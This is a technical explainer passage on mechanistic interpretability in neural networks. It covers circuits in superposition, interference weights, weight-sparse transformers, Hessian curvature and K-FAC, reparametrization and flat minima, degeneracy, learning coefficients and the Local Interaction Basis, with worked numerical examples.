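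If a network were built this way, its circuits would be easier to separate in the weights than in the neurons. Subtracting one circuit's term from every layer would remove that circuit and slightly reduce the noise in the others. Zeroing one large neuron would disturb about 20 circuits, and each would lose one of the five copies of a neuron. The separation in the weights would still be approximate, and it would fail on an input that activated too many circuits at once.

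How much superposition is possible in practice is less clear. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests the scheme with hand-coded weights that implement many rotations of two-dimensional inputs. The scheme worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. Superposition requires T to exceed D/d, so within this range the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as a circuit. At 1,000 times as wide, it could hold about 4,000 circuits, four times as many as if each circuit had its own neurons but far fewer than 250,000.

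### More features than dimensions, but not more mechanisms

Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that there is no superposition in parameter space. They claim that a network may have an overcomplete set of features in its activations but cannot have an overcomplete set of mechanisms in its weights. A set of vectors is overcomplete if it spans a space and contains more vectors than the space has dimensions, like the three features in the plane.

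They justify this limit with a counting argument. Suppose each of T unrelated circuits takes n numbers to specify, at b bits per number. The network then has to store Tnb bits. Its N weights, at b bits each, can store at most Nb bits, so T cannot exceed N/n. Circuits that do similar things can share part of their specification, so the limit applies to distinct operations.

This argument limits the number of bits the weights can store more strictly than the number of directions. A 16-bit weight could in principle record 16 independent yes-or-no choices, so information theory alone does not rule out a network with more mechanisms than weights, if the mechanisms are very simple. Ruling that out also requires assuming that each mechanism needs at least one weight's worth of information, or that noise makes such dense encodings unusable.

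The construction is meant to show the converse, that a network can come close to the limit, though much of the reasoning is heuristic. Bushnaq and Mendel wrote that they would "(sort-of) prove" their original result by induction over layers, but the induction failed. In the corrected version, the rule for placing copies guarantees that two circuit neurons share at most one large neuron, which bounds the direct leak between any two circuits. The total error is an estimate that treats the leaks from different circuits as uncorrelated and, for the worst case, their sum as normally distributed. The post also assumes that inactive circuits tolerate noise, without showing how, and its hand-coded tests revealed further details that the general mathematics leaves out. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove upper and lower bounds on the neurons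 and parameters that such computation needs. None of this shows that training produces networks like this. Bushnaq and Mendel think that real networks probably don't work exactly like their construction, and they don't know whether real data is sparse in the way that would favour it.

It is also uncertain whether the weights of shared circuits add. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, describes a network that must double two features using only one dimension. It can store them in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and recover the doubled values with ReLU(2h) and ReLU(−2h). A single weight of 2 performs both doublings. If "double feature 1" and "double feature 2" were separate components with a weight of 2 each, their weights would add up to 4 instead of the correct 2.

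The sum is correct again if the doubling is treated as a single mechanism that both features use. Olah, Turner and Conerly find this tempting here but less natural when circuits share a weight only partly and would each work best with a different value. They suspect that a shared weight is sometimes closer to the largest of the values that the circuits need than to the sum of those values. If so, methods that split a network into components that sum to its weights would misdescribe such cases.

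### Connections without a function

Superposition also affects how one interprets the connections between features. A virtual weight is the effective weight from one feature to another, found by multiplying the real weights along the path between them. Suppose a network compresses the three features from the first example into the plane and then reads each one out along its own direction. The virtual weight from each feature to its own readout is 1, and the weight to each of the other two readouts is −½. The task needs only the three weights of 1. The other six are interference weights, which exist because the directions overlap.

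Olah, Turner and Conerly trained a larger version, in which 100 features pass through 20 dimensions and each feature is active 2% of the time. It has 10,000 virtual weights, of which the task needs 100. They then trained a second network from a different random start. The needed weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

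In this network the needed weights are also larger than most others, so ignoring small weights might be enough to find them. Another network had a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and outputs that combine several features. Its needed and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

Features that never occur together can have especially strong connections. In another test, the network had two sets of 100 features, and each input contained features from only one set. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were strongly negative. Such weights can remain after training because of the ReLU in the readout. Suppose the weight from feature i to the readout of feature j is −0.9. If only i is present, at strength 1, the readout receives −0.9 and the ReLU returns 0, which is correct. The weight causes an error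 only if both features are present. If both have strength 1, the readout gives 0.1 instead of 1. If they never occur together in training, the loss doesn't penalise the weight. Someone who read only the weights would see strong inhibition between two features that never occur together.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight influences a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight rarely has much influence because other paths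 outweigh it.

The researchers estimated each virtual weight's average effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a total loss of about 3.3. Removing the same number of weights, chosen by size instead, did much more damage. Even a large, active connection can be misleading. One feature fires on line breaks, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. A second path, through attention, cancels most of that input, so together the two paths supply roughly a constant.

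Many virtual weights remain even after such filtering. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Counting only the statistically clear cases still implies tens of millions of helpful weights. These cannot all be independent mechanisms, because 2.9 million parameters determine them all. Turner and colleagues suspect that their description of the model uses the wrong units. For example, the model may treat tokens in groups, such as languages or parts of speech, and one rule about a group would then appear as thousands of connections between tokens.

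### Checking connections against inputs

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to compare strong connections in the weights of larger models with the connections that matter on a given input. A feature's contribution to a later feature is approximately the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so only the activation changes with the input.

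Their main case is a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, that activates on the word "all". They traced the circuit behind it on the prompt "The team completed all". Two of the strongest connections from earlier features appeared both in this circuit and in an analysis of the weights alone. One came from a feature in layer 18 that also responds to "all" and connects most strongly to the input tokens "All", "all" and "ALL".

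The layer 20 feature's direct connections to tokens looked random by comparison. The strongest were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but the feature doesn't activate on any of them. On the actual prompt, the largest contribution came from the token "all" (8.91), which ranking tokens by weight had missed, just ahead of the layer 18 feature (8.03). Another feature, which responds to plant-dwelling insects, had a strong connection from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

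To address this, the researchers treat unusually strong connections as candidates and run each candidate token through the model by itself, keeping it only if it activates the feature. This method produced a description for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in a Llama model. The test can also reject real connections. For example, a feature for plotting code in Python has a strong connection from an earlier feature that responds to "plots" and "plotted", but these words alone do not activate the plotting-code feature. The connection may well matter inside a program, but neither the weights nor the single-word test can show whether it does.

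Interpreting weights therefore requires statistics of the data, especially how often two features are active together. Suppose a virtual weight of 5 connects two features that are active together on one input in a million, and a virtual weight of 0.5 connects two that are active together on one input in ten. If the features have strength 1 on those inputs, the average contributions are 0.000005 and 0.05, so the smaller weight contributes 10,000 times as much on average.

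A drawback of these corrections is that the result again depends on the choice of dataset, as it does for sparse autoencoders. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that one of them often changes the weights substantially. An interference weight is also a real part of the network, and an unusual input may activate both of the features it connects. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think it is likely that safety research can mostly ignore these weights, but say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

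### Training networks to share less

Another approach is to discourage sharing during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and can take part in only a few computations.

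They then looked for circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark closes a string. A node in these circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads from or writes to the activations that all blocks share. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15 with every other node frozen at its average activation over the training data. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with equal training loss. Freezing only the nodes in the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient. Neither test measures whether the model can still do the other tasks after one circuit is removed, which separability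 would also require.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit consists of 9 of them. A circuit that counts nested brackets shares more. A simplified diagram of it has only 4 edges, but its six channels have 283. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

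The bracket circuit made it possible to predict a failure of the whole model. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did close long nested lists with too few brackets.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Larger models reduce this trade-off, though the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

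The small circuits may also be partly a product of the pruning. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results but found evidence that pruning can produce circuits that the original model does not really use. Suppose node A pushes the output towards the right answer, node B cancels A's effect, and node C determines the output. If pruning removes B and C, A can look like a complete circuit, although it makes no net difference in the full model.

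The 16-fold difference shows that pruning whole nodes does not isolate small circuits in ordinary dense models, but not that these models' mechanisms are 16 times as complicated. In the construction with five copies, a circuit with 10 neurons per layer occupies 50 large neurons in each layer, so pruning by neuron would make it look five times its actual size.

Some direct evidence suggests that sparse and dense models compute similarly. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. An edit on a different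 task had a weaker effect. Because these edits alter activations, they are stronger evidence that the models share a representation than that they share an arrangement of weights.

Dense models may also be less tangled than the comparison suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

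## What the Hessian measures and what depends on the choice of coordinates

Most models in use have dense weights, so researchers need a way to find circuits in models that weren't trained to be sparse. One idea is to measure how the loss responds to changes in the weights. Changing weights that carry out a computation the model needs should raise the loss, while changing weights that do nothing should not. The Hessian describes this response for small changes in every direction in parameter space.

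### Curvature and its directions

The Hessian H has one row and one column for each parameter. The entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss L with respect to parameters i and j. For a small change τ of the original weights θ₀,

L(θ₀ + τ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀτ + ½τᵀHτ

where g is the gradient. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the last term alone determines how much the loss rises.

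The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Starting from a minimum, a step of length δ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds ½λδ² to the loss. Suppose a model has two weights and its Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The eigenvectors lie along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. Raising both weights by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the loss, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 adds 0.01. The diagonal entries, which are both 2, do not show this difference.

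### The Gauss–Newton term and the residual

The Jacobian from the section on adding weight changes reappears inside the Hessian. Take a model with one output f, a target y and a loss ℓ(f, y) on one input. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is ℓ′Jᵀ, where ℓ′ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to f. Both factors depend on the weights, so differentiating again gives two terms:

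ℓ″JᵀJ + ℓ′∇²f

Here ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For half the squared error, ½(f − y)², ℓ′ is f − y and ℓ″ is 1. Averaging over the inputs then gives

H = average of JᵀJ + average of (f − y)∇²f

The average of JᵀJ is the Gauss–Newton term, the same matrix that measured interference between task vectors. The other term, the residual, vanishes when the model's outputs match the targets, as Kühn and Rosenow (2026) note in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*. It also vanishes if the output is linear in the weights, because ∇²f is then zero.

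The neuron a·ReLU(wx) illustrates how the residual affects the Hessian. At (w, a) = (2, 3) and x = 1, the output is 6 and J is (3, 2). If the target is also 6, the Hessian has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), with eigenvalues 13 and 0, and the flat direction is (2, −3). If the target is 5 instead, the rows become (9, 7) and (7, 4), and the eigenvalues are about 13.9 and −0.9. The neuron still has its scaling symmetry, but a straight step along (2, −3) leaves the curve aw = 6. The product becomes (2 + 2t)(3 − 3t) = 6 − 6t², so the output falls slightly towards 5, which lowers the loss.

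*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this complication by using the original model's outputs as the targets. Its "behavioural loss" is the average squared distance between those outputs and the altered model's outputs on the same inputs. This loss is zero at the original weights, however badly the model fits its training data, so the residual is zero there too. The behavioural loss also suits the study of circuits because it distinguishes models that behave differently but can have equal training loss, such as one that answers only the first half of the questions correctly and one that answers only the second half correctly.

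Language models normally train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct next token. For this loss, the Gauss–Newton term weights some outputs more than others, but it still does not depend on the labels. It equals the Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of how strongly a model's predictions respond to changes in its parameters.

The Hessian also measures how two weight changes interact. Near a minimum, making changes τ₁ and τ₂ together raises the loss by τ₁ᵀHτ₂ more than the sum of their separate effects. With squared error and no residual, this interaction is the average over inputs of (Jτ₁)(Jτ₂), the product of the output changes each causes to first order. If two circuits never affect the output on the same input, their interaction is zero.

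However, an interaction of zero does not show that two circuits are separable. Suppose τ₁ changes the output by 1 on each of two inputs, and τ₂ changes it by 1 on one input and −1 on the other. The products of these changes sum to zero, so the interaction is zero, even though τ₁ and τ₂ both change the output on both inputs. Two different eigenvectors of the Hessian always have zero interaction, whatever the network computes, so this is not evidence that they are separate circuits.

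### How activations enter the curvature of a layer

For the weights of a single layer, the Gauss–Newton term has a simpler structure. Let h be the layer's input vector and p = Wh the sums it computes before any nonlinear function. Changing the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount changes pᵢ by that amount times hⱼ. If gᵢ now stands for the derivative of the model's output with respect to pᵢ, the derivative of the output with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢhⱼ. The Gauss–Newton entry for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₘ is therefore the average of

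gᵢgₖhⱼhₘ

over the inputs. Up to this point the derivation is exact. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the average of the product with a product of averages:

(average of gᵢgₖ) × (average of hⱼhₘ)

The averages of hⱼhₘ form the input covariance, and the averages of gᵢgₖ form the output-gradient covariance. Neither subtracts the mean, as a covariance usually would. K-FAC also treats the weights of different layers as if they did not interact. Bushnaq and colleagues call both steps strong assumptions, though they note that Martens and Grosse tested them in small networks.

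The curvature of the loss with respect to a layer's weights depends on the covariance of the activations the layer receives as input. If these activations are always zero along some direction, the loss has no curvature in the weights applied to that direction. The curvature is high when the activations vary strongly along the direction and the network's output depends on what those weights compute.

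Under K-FAC, each eigenvector is a weight matrix of rank one. It reads the layer's input along an eigenvector of the input covariance and writes along an eigenvector of the output-gradient covariance, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. Using the two covariance matrices in place of the full Hessian saves a great deal of computation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two covariance matrices have two million in total.

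What K-FAC gives up is information about which activations and gradients occur together. Take the toy network on inputs A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), equally often. The output-gradient vector at the hidden layer is (1, 0) on A and (0, 3) on B. The first-layer weights then have these curvatures:

| Weight | Gauss–Newton | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₂ to neuron 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
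| x₁ to neuron 2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| x₂ to neuron 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The weight from x₂ to neuron 1 has no curvature because neuron 1 is off whenever x₂ is present. K-FAC accounts for how often x₂ is present and how strongly the output depends on neuron 1, but not for the fact that the output depends on neuron 1 only when x₂ is absent. The exact curvatures connect each input to one neuron, as the two circuits do, whereas K-FAC gives each neuron's two weights the same curvature. This case is extreme because the activations and gradients are completely dependent, but some dependence is likely wherever different inputs use different circuits.

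### Frequency and overlap

Curvature is simplest to compare with features in a linear layer with one output, y = w·h, and half the squared error as the loss. The Jacobian is h, and the Hessian has no residual term because the output is linear in w. The Hessian is therefore exactly the input covariance, the average of hhᵀ.

Suppose that 90% of inputs contain a feature with direction (1, 0) and the other 10% contain one with direction (0, 1), always at strength 1. The Hessian is then diagonal, with entries 0.9 and 0.1. Its eigenvectors are the two feature directions, and its eigenvalues are the features' frequencies. Changing the response to either feature by 1 alters the output by the same amount on the inputs that contain it. The curvature for the rare feature is nine times lower only because fewer inputs contain it. If the rare feature had strength 3, its curvature would be 0.1 × 3² = 0.9,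 the same as the common feature's.

Now suppose the two features are equally common but 60 degrees apart, with directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (½, √3/2). The Hessian is half of f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ, with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25. The corresponding eigenvectors lie along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, so neither is a feature direction. Moving w along the sum changes the responses to both features equally, and moving it along the difference changes them by equal amounts in opposite directions.

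The two responses can still be changed separately. Moving w at right angles to f₂, along (√3/2, −½), changes the response to feature 1 and leaves the response to feature 2 alone. Moving it at right angles to f₁ does the reverse. Both directions have curvature 0.375, and they do not interact. An experimenter who already knew the features could easily find these directions, but the eigenvectors do not reveal them.

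If the features are still 60 degrees apart but one occurs on 90% of inputs and the other on 10%, the highest-curvature eigenvector lies within 3 degrees of the common feature. The low-curvature eigenvector lies 33 degrees from the rare feature, but within 3 degrees of the step that changes only the response to that feature. A step along this eigenvector is therefore close to a selective edit in this case, which gives some reason to try editing a model by curvature.

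Eigenvectors also become arbitrary when their eigenvalues are equal. With two orthogonal features at 50% each, the Hessian is half the identity matrix, and every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. A computer will return one perpendicular pair, but any other pair would fit the data equally well. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, small changes to the Hessian can rotate the eigenvectors a lot. If the diagonal entries are 0.51 and 0.49, an off-diagonal entry of 0.01 rotates the eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees, and a small sample of inputs could easily produce an entry of that size.

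### One function, many curvatures

The examples so far kept the function's description fixed. For the neuron a·ReLU(wx), all positive weights with aw = 6 compute the same function, because of the scaling symmetry. At x = 1 with no residual, the Hessian has rows (a², aw) and (aw, w²), and its eigenvalues are a² + w² and 0.

| (w, a) | Curvature of w alone | Curvature of a alone | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
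| (1, 6) | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| (2, 3) | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| (6, 1) | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| (0.1, 60) | 3,600 | 0.01 | 3,600.01 |

A network could contain one neuron at (1, 6) and another at (2, 3), each responding to its own input. Sensitivity as measured by the Hessian would be nearly three times as high for the first neuron, although both contribute equally to the output.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry to challenge the popular explanation that neural networks do well on new data because training tends to find flat minima, which generalise better than sharp ones. They proved that any minimum of a ReLU network where the Hessian is nonzero has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's top eigenvalue is as large as one likes. The networks at the two minima give the same output on every input, so they generalise equally well.

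Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the layers of a deeper network can raise many of the Hessian's eigenvalues at once, not just the largest. If the Hessian has rank 1,500 and the smallest layer has 100 weights, for example, rescaling can make at least 1,400 eigenvalues arbitrarily large. Measuring flatness by volume doesn't distinguish between minima either, because in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers lies in a connected region of infinite volume where the loss is nearly constant.

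Deep linear networks have the same problem as ReLU networks. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives a lower bound on the top Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum, and this bound grows without limit as the weights of any one layer shrink. The product w₁w₂w₃ from the earlier example behaves the same way. When the residual is zero, the top eigenvalue is the squared length of the product's gradient, which is 84 at (1, 2, 4) and 48 at (2, 2, 2), although the product is 8 at both points.

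Training favors some equivalent weights over others, so these constructions matter less in practice. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) examines paths of low loss between separately trained versions of an image classifier. The curvature rises sharply along these paths and falls again only near the trained networks, which therefore seem to sit in comparatively flat regions. However, points along a path may compute different functions, so this result does not show that training settles on one curvature for each function.

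### Curvature relative to a metric

Dinh and colleagues also made a more general argument that does not rely on symmetry. If we describe the same network by storing η = 10w in place of the weight w, the curvature with respect to η is 100 times smaller than with respect to w. More elaborate changes of coordinates can make any chosen minimum look sharper or flatter than the others. Some coordinate changes are in common use, such as weight normalisation, which stores the length of a weight vector separately from its direction.

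Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) reply in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that the inconsistency comes from leaving out the metric, a rule for measuring the length of a weight change. In any given coordinates, a matrix M represents the metric, and researchers usually take M to be the identity without saying so. If they write M explicitly and convert it whenever they change coordinates, the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of M⁻¹H at a minimum stay the same.

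Suppose that the loss has curvature 1 with respect to w and that M is also 1. A step of 1 in η is a step of 0.1 in w, so its squared length is 0.01, and M becomes 0.01 when we change from w to η. The curvature also becomes 0.01, so their ratio is still 1.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) offers a related reply, comparing the curvature of the loss with the strength of the penalty on large weights. Rescaling the weights means rescaling the penalty too, to keep the same model, and the ratio of curvature to penalty does not change. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) argues instead that curvature should not be invariant, and that researchers should compare flatness only relative to the parameter space in which they measured it.

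These replies deal with changes of coordinates. They do not remove the difference between the neurons at (1, 6) and (2, 3), which are two points in the same parameter space and still have top eigenvalues of 37 and 13 under the usual metric. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave symmetries to future work.

Measuring the length of a weight change by how much it changes the model's outputs does not solve both problems. Dinh and colleagues point out that such a metric is singular. A step along a symmetry has length zero, so M has no inverse. Also, when the residual vanishes under squared error, a metric that measures the average squared change in the outputs equals the Hessian. Comparing the two would give 1 in every direction that affects the outputs, so the comparison could not rank those directions.

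Multiplying each weight by its derivative made gradient scores independent of rescaling, and a similar correction works for the curvature of a single ReLU neuron. Multiplying the curvature with respect to w by w² gives a²w² = 36 in every row of the table. This correction does not help with the changes of basis inside attention.

Unlike sharpness, the number of flat directions at a minimum, counted as zero eigenvalues of the Hessian H, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. For example, rescaling the weights turns H into DHD, where D is an invertible matrix, and DHD has as many zero eigenvalues as H. But trained networks rarely have eigenvalues of exactly zero, and the size of a small eigenvalue does depend on the coordinates.

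### Three sources of flat directions

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three features of a network's internal structure that make directions in parameter space flat, but they do not claim that the list is complete. All three are degeneracies that depend on the data, so they need not be exact symmetries.

**Dependent activations.** Suppose one neuron's activation always equals the sum of two others, h₃ = h₁ + h₂. If a neuron in the next layer has weights (2, 1, 3) on these activations, it receives 2h₁ + h₂ + 3h₃. Adding any number c to the first two weights and subtracting c from the third leaves this sum unchanged. The same is true for every neuron in the next layer, so if that layer has 500 neurons, this one dependency gives 500 flat directions.

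The freedom exists only on inputs where the dependency holds. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a penalty on large weights makes this limit less dangerous on unfamiliar inputs. The penalty pushes the weights that read an unused direction towards zero, so if activations later vary along that direction, the variation tends to have little effect on the network.

**Dependent gradients.** Moving a layer's sums in some direction may leave the output unchanged to first order. Weight changes that move the sums in that direction then have zero curvature, which gives one flat direction in weight space for each of the layer's inputs. The loss may still change at higher order along these directions. For example, suppose later layers square a sum p that is zero on all the data. The derivative of p² is zero there, but moving p by δ still changes the output by δ² and raises the behavioural loss in proportion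 to δ⁴.

Two ReLU neurons are synchronised if they are on for exactly the same inputs. Both are linear whenever they are on, so mixing their activations doesn't change the network's output if the output weights compensate. For example, (h₁, h₂) can become (h₁, h₁ + h₂). A block of three synchronised neurons has nine free directions if the sums they compute are linearly independent, and three of these are the ordinary rescalings of single neurons. Two attention heads with identical attention patterns can similarly exchange parts of their values, which gives 8,192 free directions when each head has 64 coordinates.

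Bushnaq and colleagues connect two of these sources, dependent activations and synchronised neurons, to the search for circuits. In the example with h₃ = h₁ + h₂, changing the receiving weights from (2, 1, 3) to (5, 4, 0) disconnects neuron 3 without changing the network's output on the data. With synchronised neurons, a change of coordinates can turn part of the weight matrix into the identity, so that each variable in that block connects to only one variable in the matching block of the previous layer. Working through the layers in order, they show that each degree of freedom from these two sources allows at least one interaction to be removed.

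This is a reason to expect a simpler description of a degenerate network, but not a unique one. Since h₁ = h₃ − h₂, the weights (0, −1, 5) would work equally well, and they disconnect neuron 1 instead. The construction also requires exact dependencies, which real networks do not have, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not recommend it for practical use.

They also argue that networks made of separate modules should tend to be more degenerate. If two modules do not interact, moving along a flat direction in one does not affect the flat directions in the other, so the network keeps the flat directions of both. If the modules share variables, their flat directions may conflict. Combined with a bias in training towards degenerate solutions, this would favour separable circuits. The argument is heuristic and assumes other things are equal, and they acknowledge that networks may have no modular solutions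 with low loss.

### Where the quadratic picture fails

A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian can mean that a weight has no effect on the loss, or that its effect begins at a power higher than the second. The losses w⁴ and 0 both have zero curvature at w = 0, but only the second stays the same when w changes. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, distinguishes the two cases by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum that have a loss less than ε above the loss at the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks as a power of ε, and the exponent is called the local learning coefficient.

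For the loss w², the allowed settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so V = 2ε^½ and the coefficient is ½. For w⁴ the volume is 2ε^¼ and the coefficient is ¼. Twice the coefficient gives an effective number of parameters:

| Loss near the minimum | Rank of the Hessian | Learning coefficient | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| No dependence on w | 0 | 0 | 0 |
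| w₁²w₂² | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The last row describes two weights that are each free only while the other is zero. An example is a linear neuron that computes w₂w₁x and starts with both weights at zero. Changing either weight alone leaves the output the same, but changing both changes it. The settings with zero loss form a cross. At its centre the Hessian is zero in both directions, but there is only one degree of freedom because only one weight can move away from zero without raising the loss.

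The learning coefficient does not depend on the units of the weights. Storing 10w in place of a weight w multiplies every volume by 10 but does not change the power of ε with which the volumes scale. When each weight either contributes a quadratic term or has no effect, the coefficient is half the rank of the Hessian. In theory, an idealised Bayesian learner favours settings with a low coefficient, though Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the theory's results apply directly only at the global minimum of the loss.

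A trained network only approximates the algorithm it implements, so an interpreter usually doesn't want the limit of vanishing ε. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure the coefficient at a finite ε, using the behavioural loss. Suppose the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴. The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The weight counts as one effective parameter when ε is far below 0.0002, because the quadratic term dominates, and as half a parameter when ε is far above it, because the quartic term dominates. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of ε as an open problem and suggest, for example, using the variation between models trained from different random starts.

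The coefficient is a single number for a whole region of parameter space. It can indicate that a network uses fewer parameters than it has, but not which weights belong to which circuit.

### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to get from degeneracy to circuits by finding better directions in activation space. Their method first applies principal component analysis to each layer's activations, drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to equal variance. It then works backwards from the output, computing how strongly each direction affects the next layer. It discards directions with no effect and rotates the others to make the interactions between layers as sparse as possible. The two stages remove flat directions that come from dependent activations and dependent gradients, respectively.

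The researchers compared the result with principal component analysis alone, first on five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Across the five models, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant directions under principal component analysis and 3 under the new method. With the new method, interactions across attention were sparser in all five models, but those across the MLP were sparser in only three. Individual directions were not consistently easier to interpret.

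The results were clearer for five networks that classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Interactions were sparser in every layer of every network, and in one network 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. The method also found one direction that distinguishes animals from vehicles, whereas principal component analysis had spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This supports their interpretation of the direction, although the category explained only 54% of its variance.

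Language models did not show the same benefit. In GPT-2 small, 80% to 95% of the interactions could be removed with a loss increase below 0.1 under both the new method and principal component analysis, and the new method was only slightly and unreliably better. Its first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning, and the graph of interactions did not divide into modules. In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, the new method gave consistently sparser interactions than principal component analysis.

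Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, while language models may use superposition. That fits the example of two features 60 degrees apart, which did not match the eigenvectors even in two dimensions. But the method could also have failed because its theory relied on K-FAC's independence assumptions, which may not have held.

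### Near-zero eigenvalues and broken symmetries

The Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and very many close to zero. In July 2026, Kühn and Rosenow proposed that most of the small ones come from symmetries that the activation function breaks only weakly. A two-layer linear network allows any change of basis between its layers, as an attention head does between its value and output matrices. A linear layer behaves as if all its neurons were synchronised. ReLU removes most of this freedom, leaving only the rescaling of individual neurons.

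One test of the idea used a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, which has 460 weights. Without a nonlinear function, the network computes a 3×20 matrix, so only 60 directions have curvature and the other 400 are flat. The hidden neurons were then changed gradually from linear to ReLU by multiplying their negative sums by 1 − s, with s rising from 0 to 1. Of the 400 eigenvalues that started at zero, the 20 that belong to rescaling stayed at zero and the other 380 grew in proportion to s².

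They also measured the overlap of each ReLU eigenvector with the 400 symmetry directions of the linear network. An overlap of 1 means the eigenvector lies entirely within the span of those directions. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues had overlaps close to 1, but a random vector would have an overlap of 0.87, because the symmetry directions make up most of the space. The sharpest eigenvectors had low overlaps, close to zero for about 60 of them, which is much stronger evidence.

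A larger test used a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 to 53% accuracy. The researchers first rescaled the images so that 100 directions carried almost all the variance. For comparison, they removed the nonlinear functions between the layers and kept the trained weights. Only nine of the ten output scores are independent for this purpose, because adding the same number to all ten doesn't change the predictions. The linear network therefore has 100 × 9 = 900 directions with curvature.

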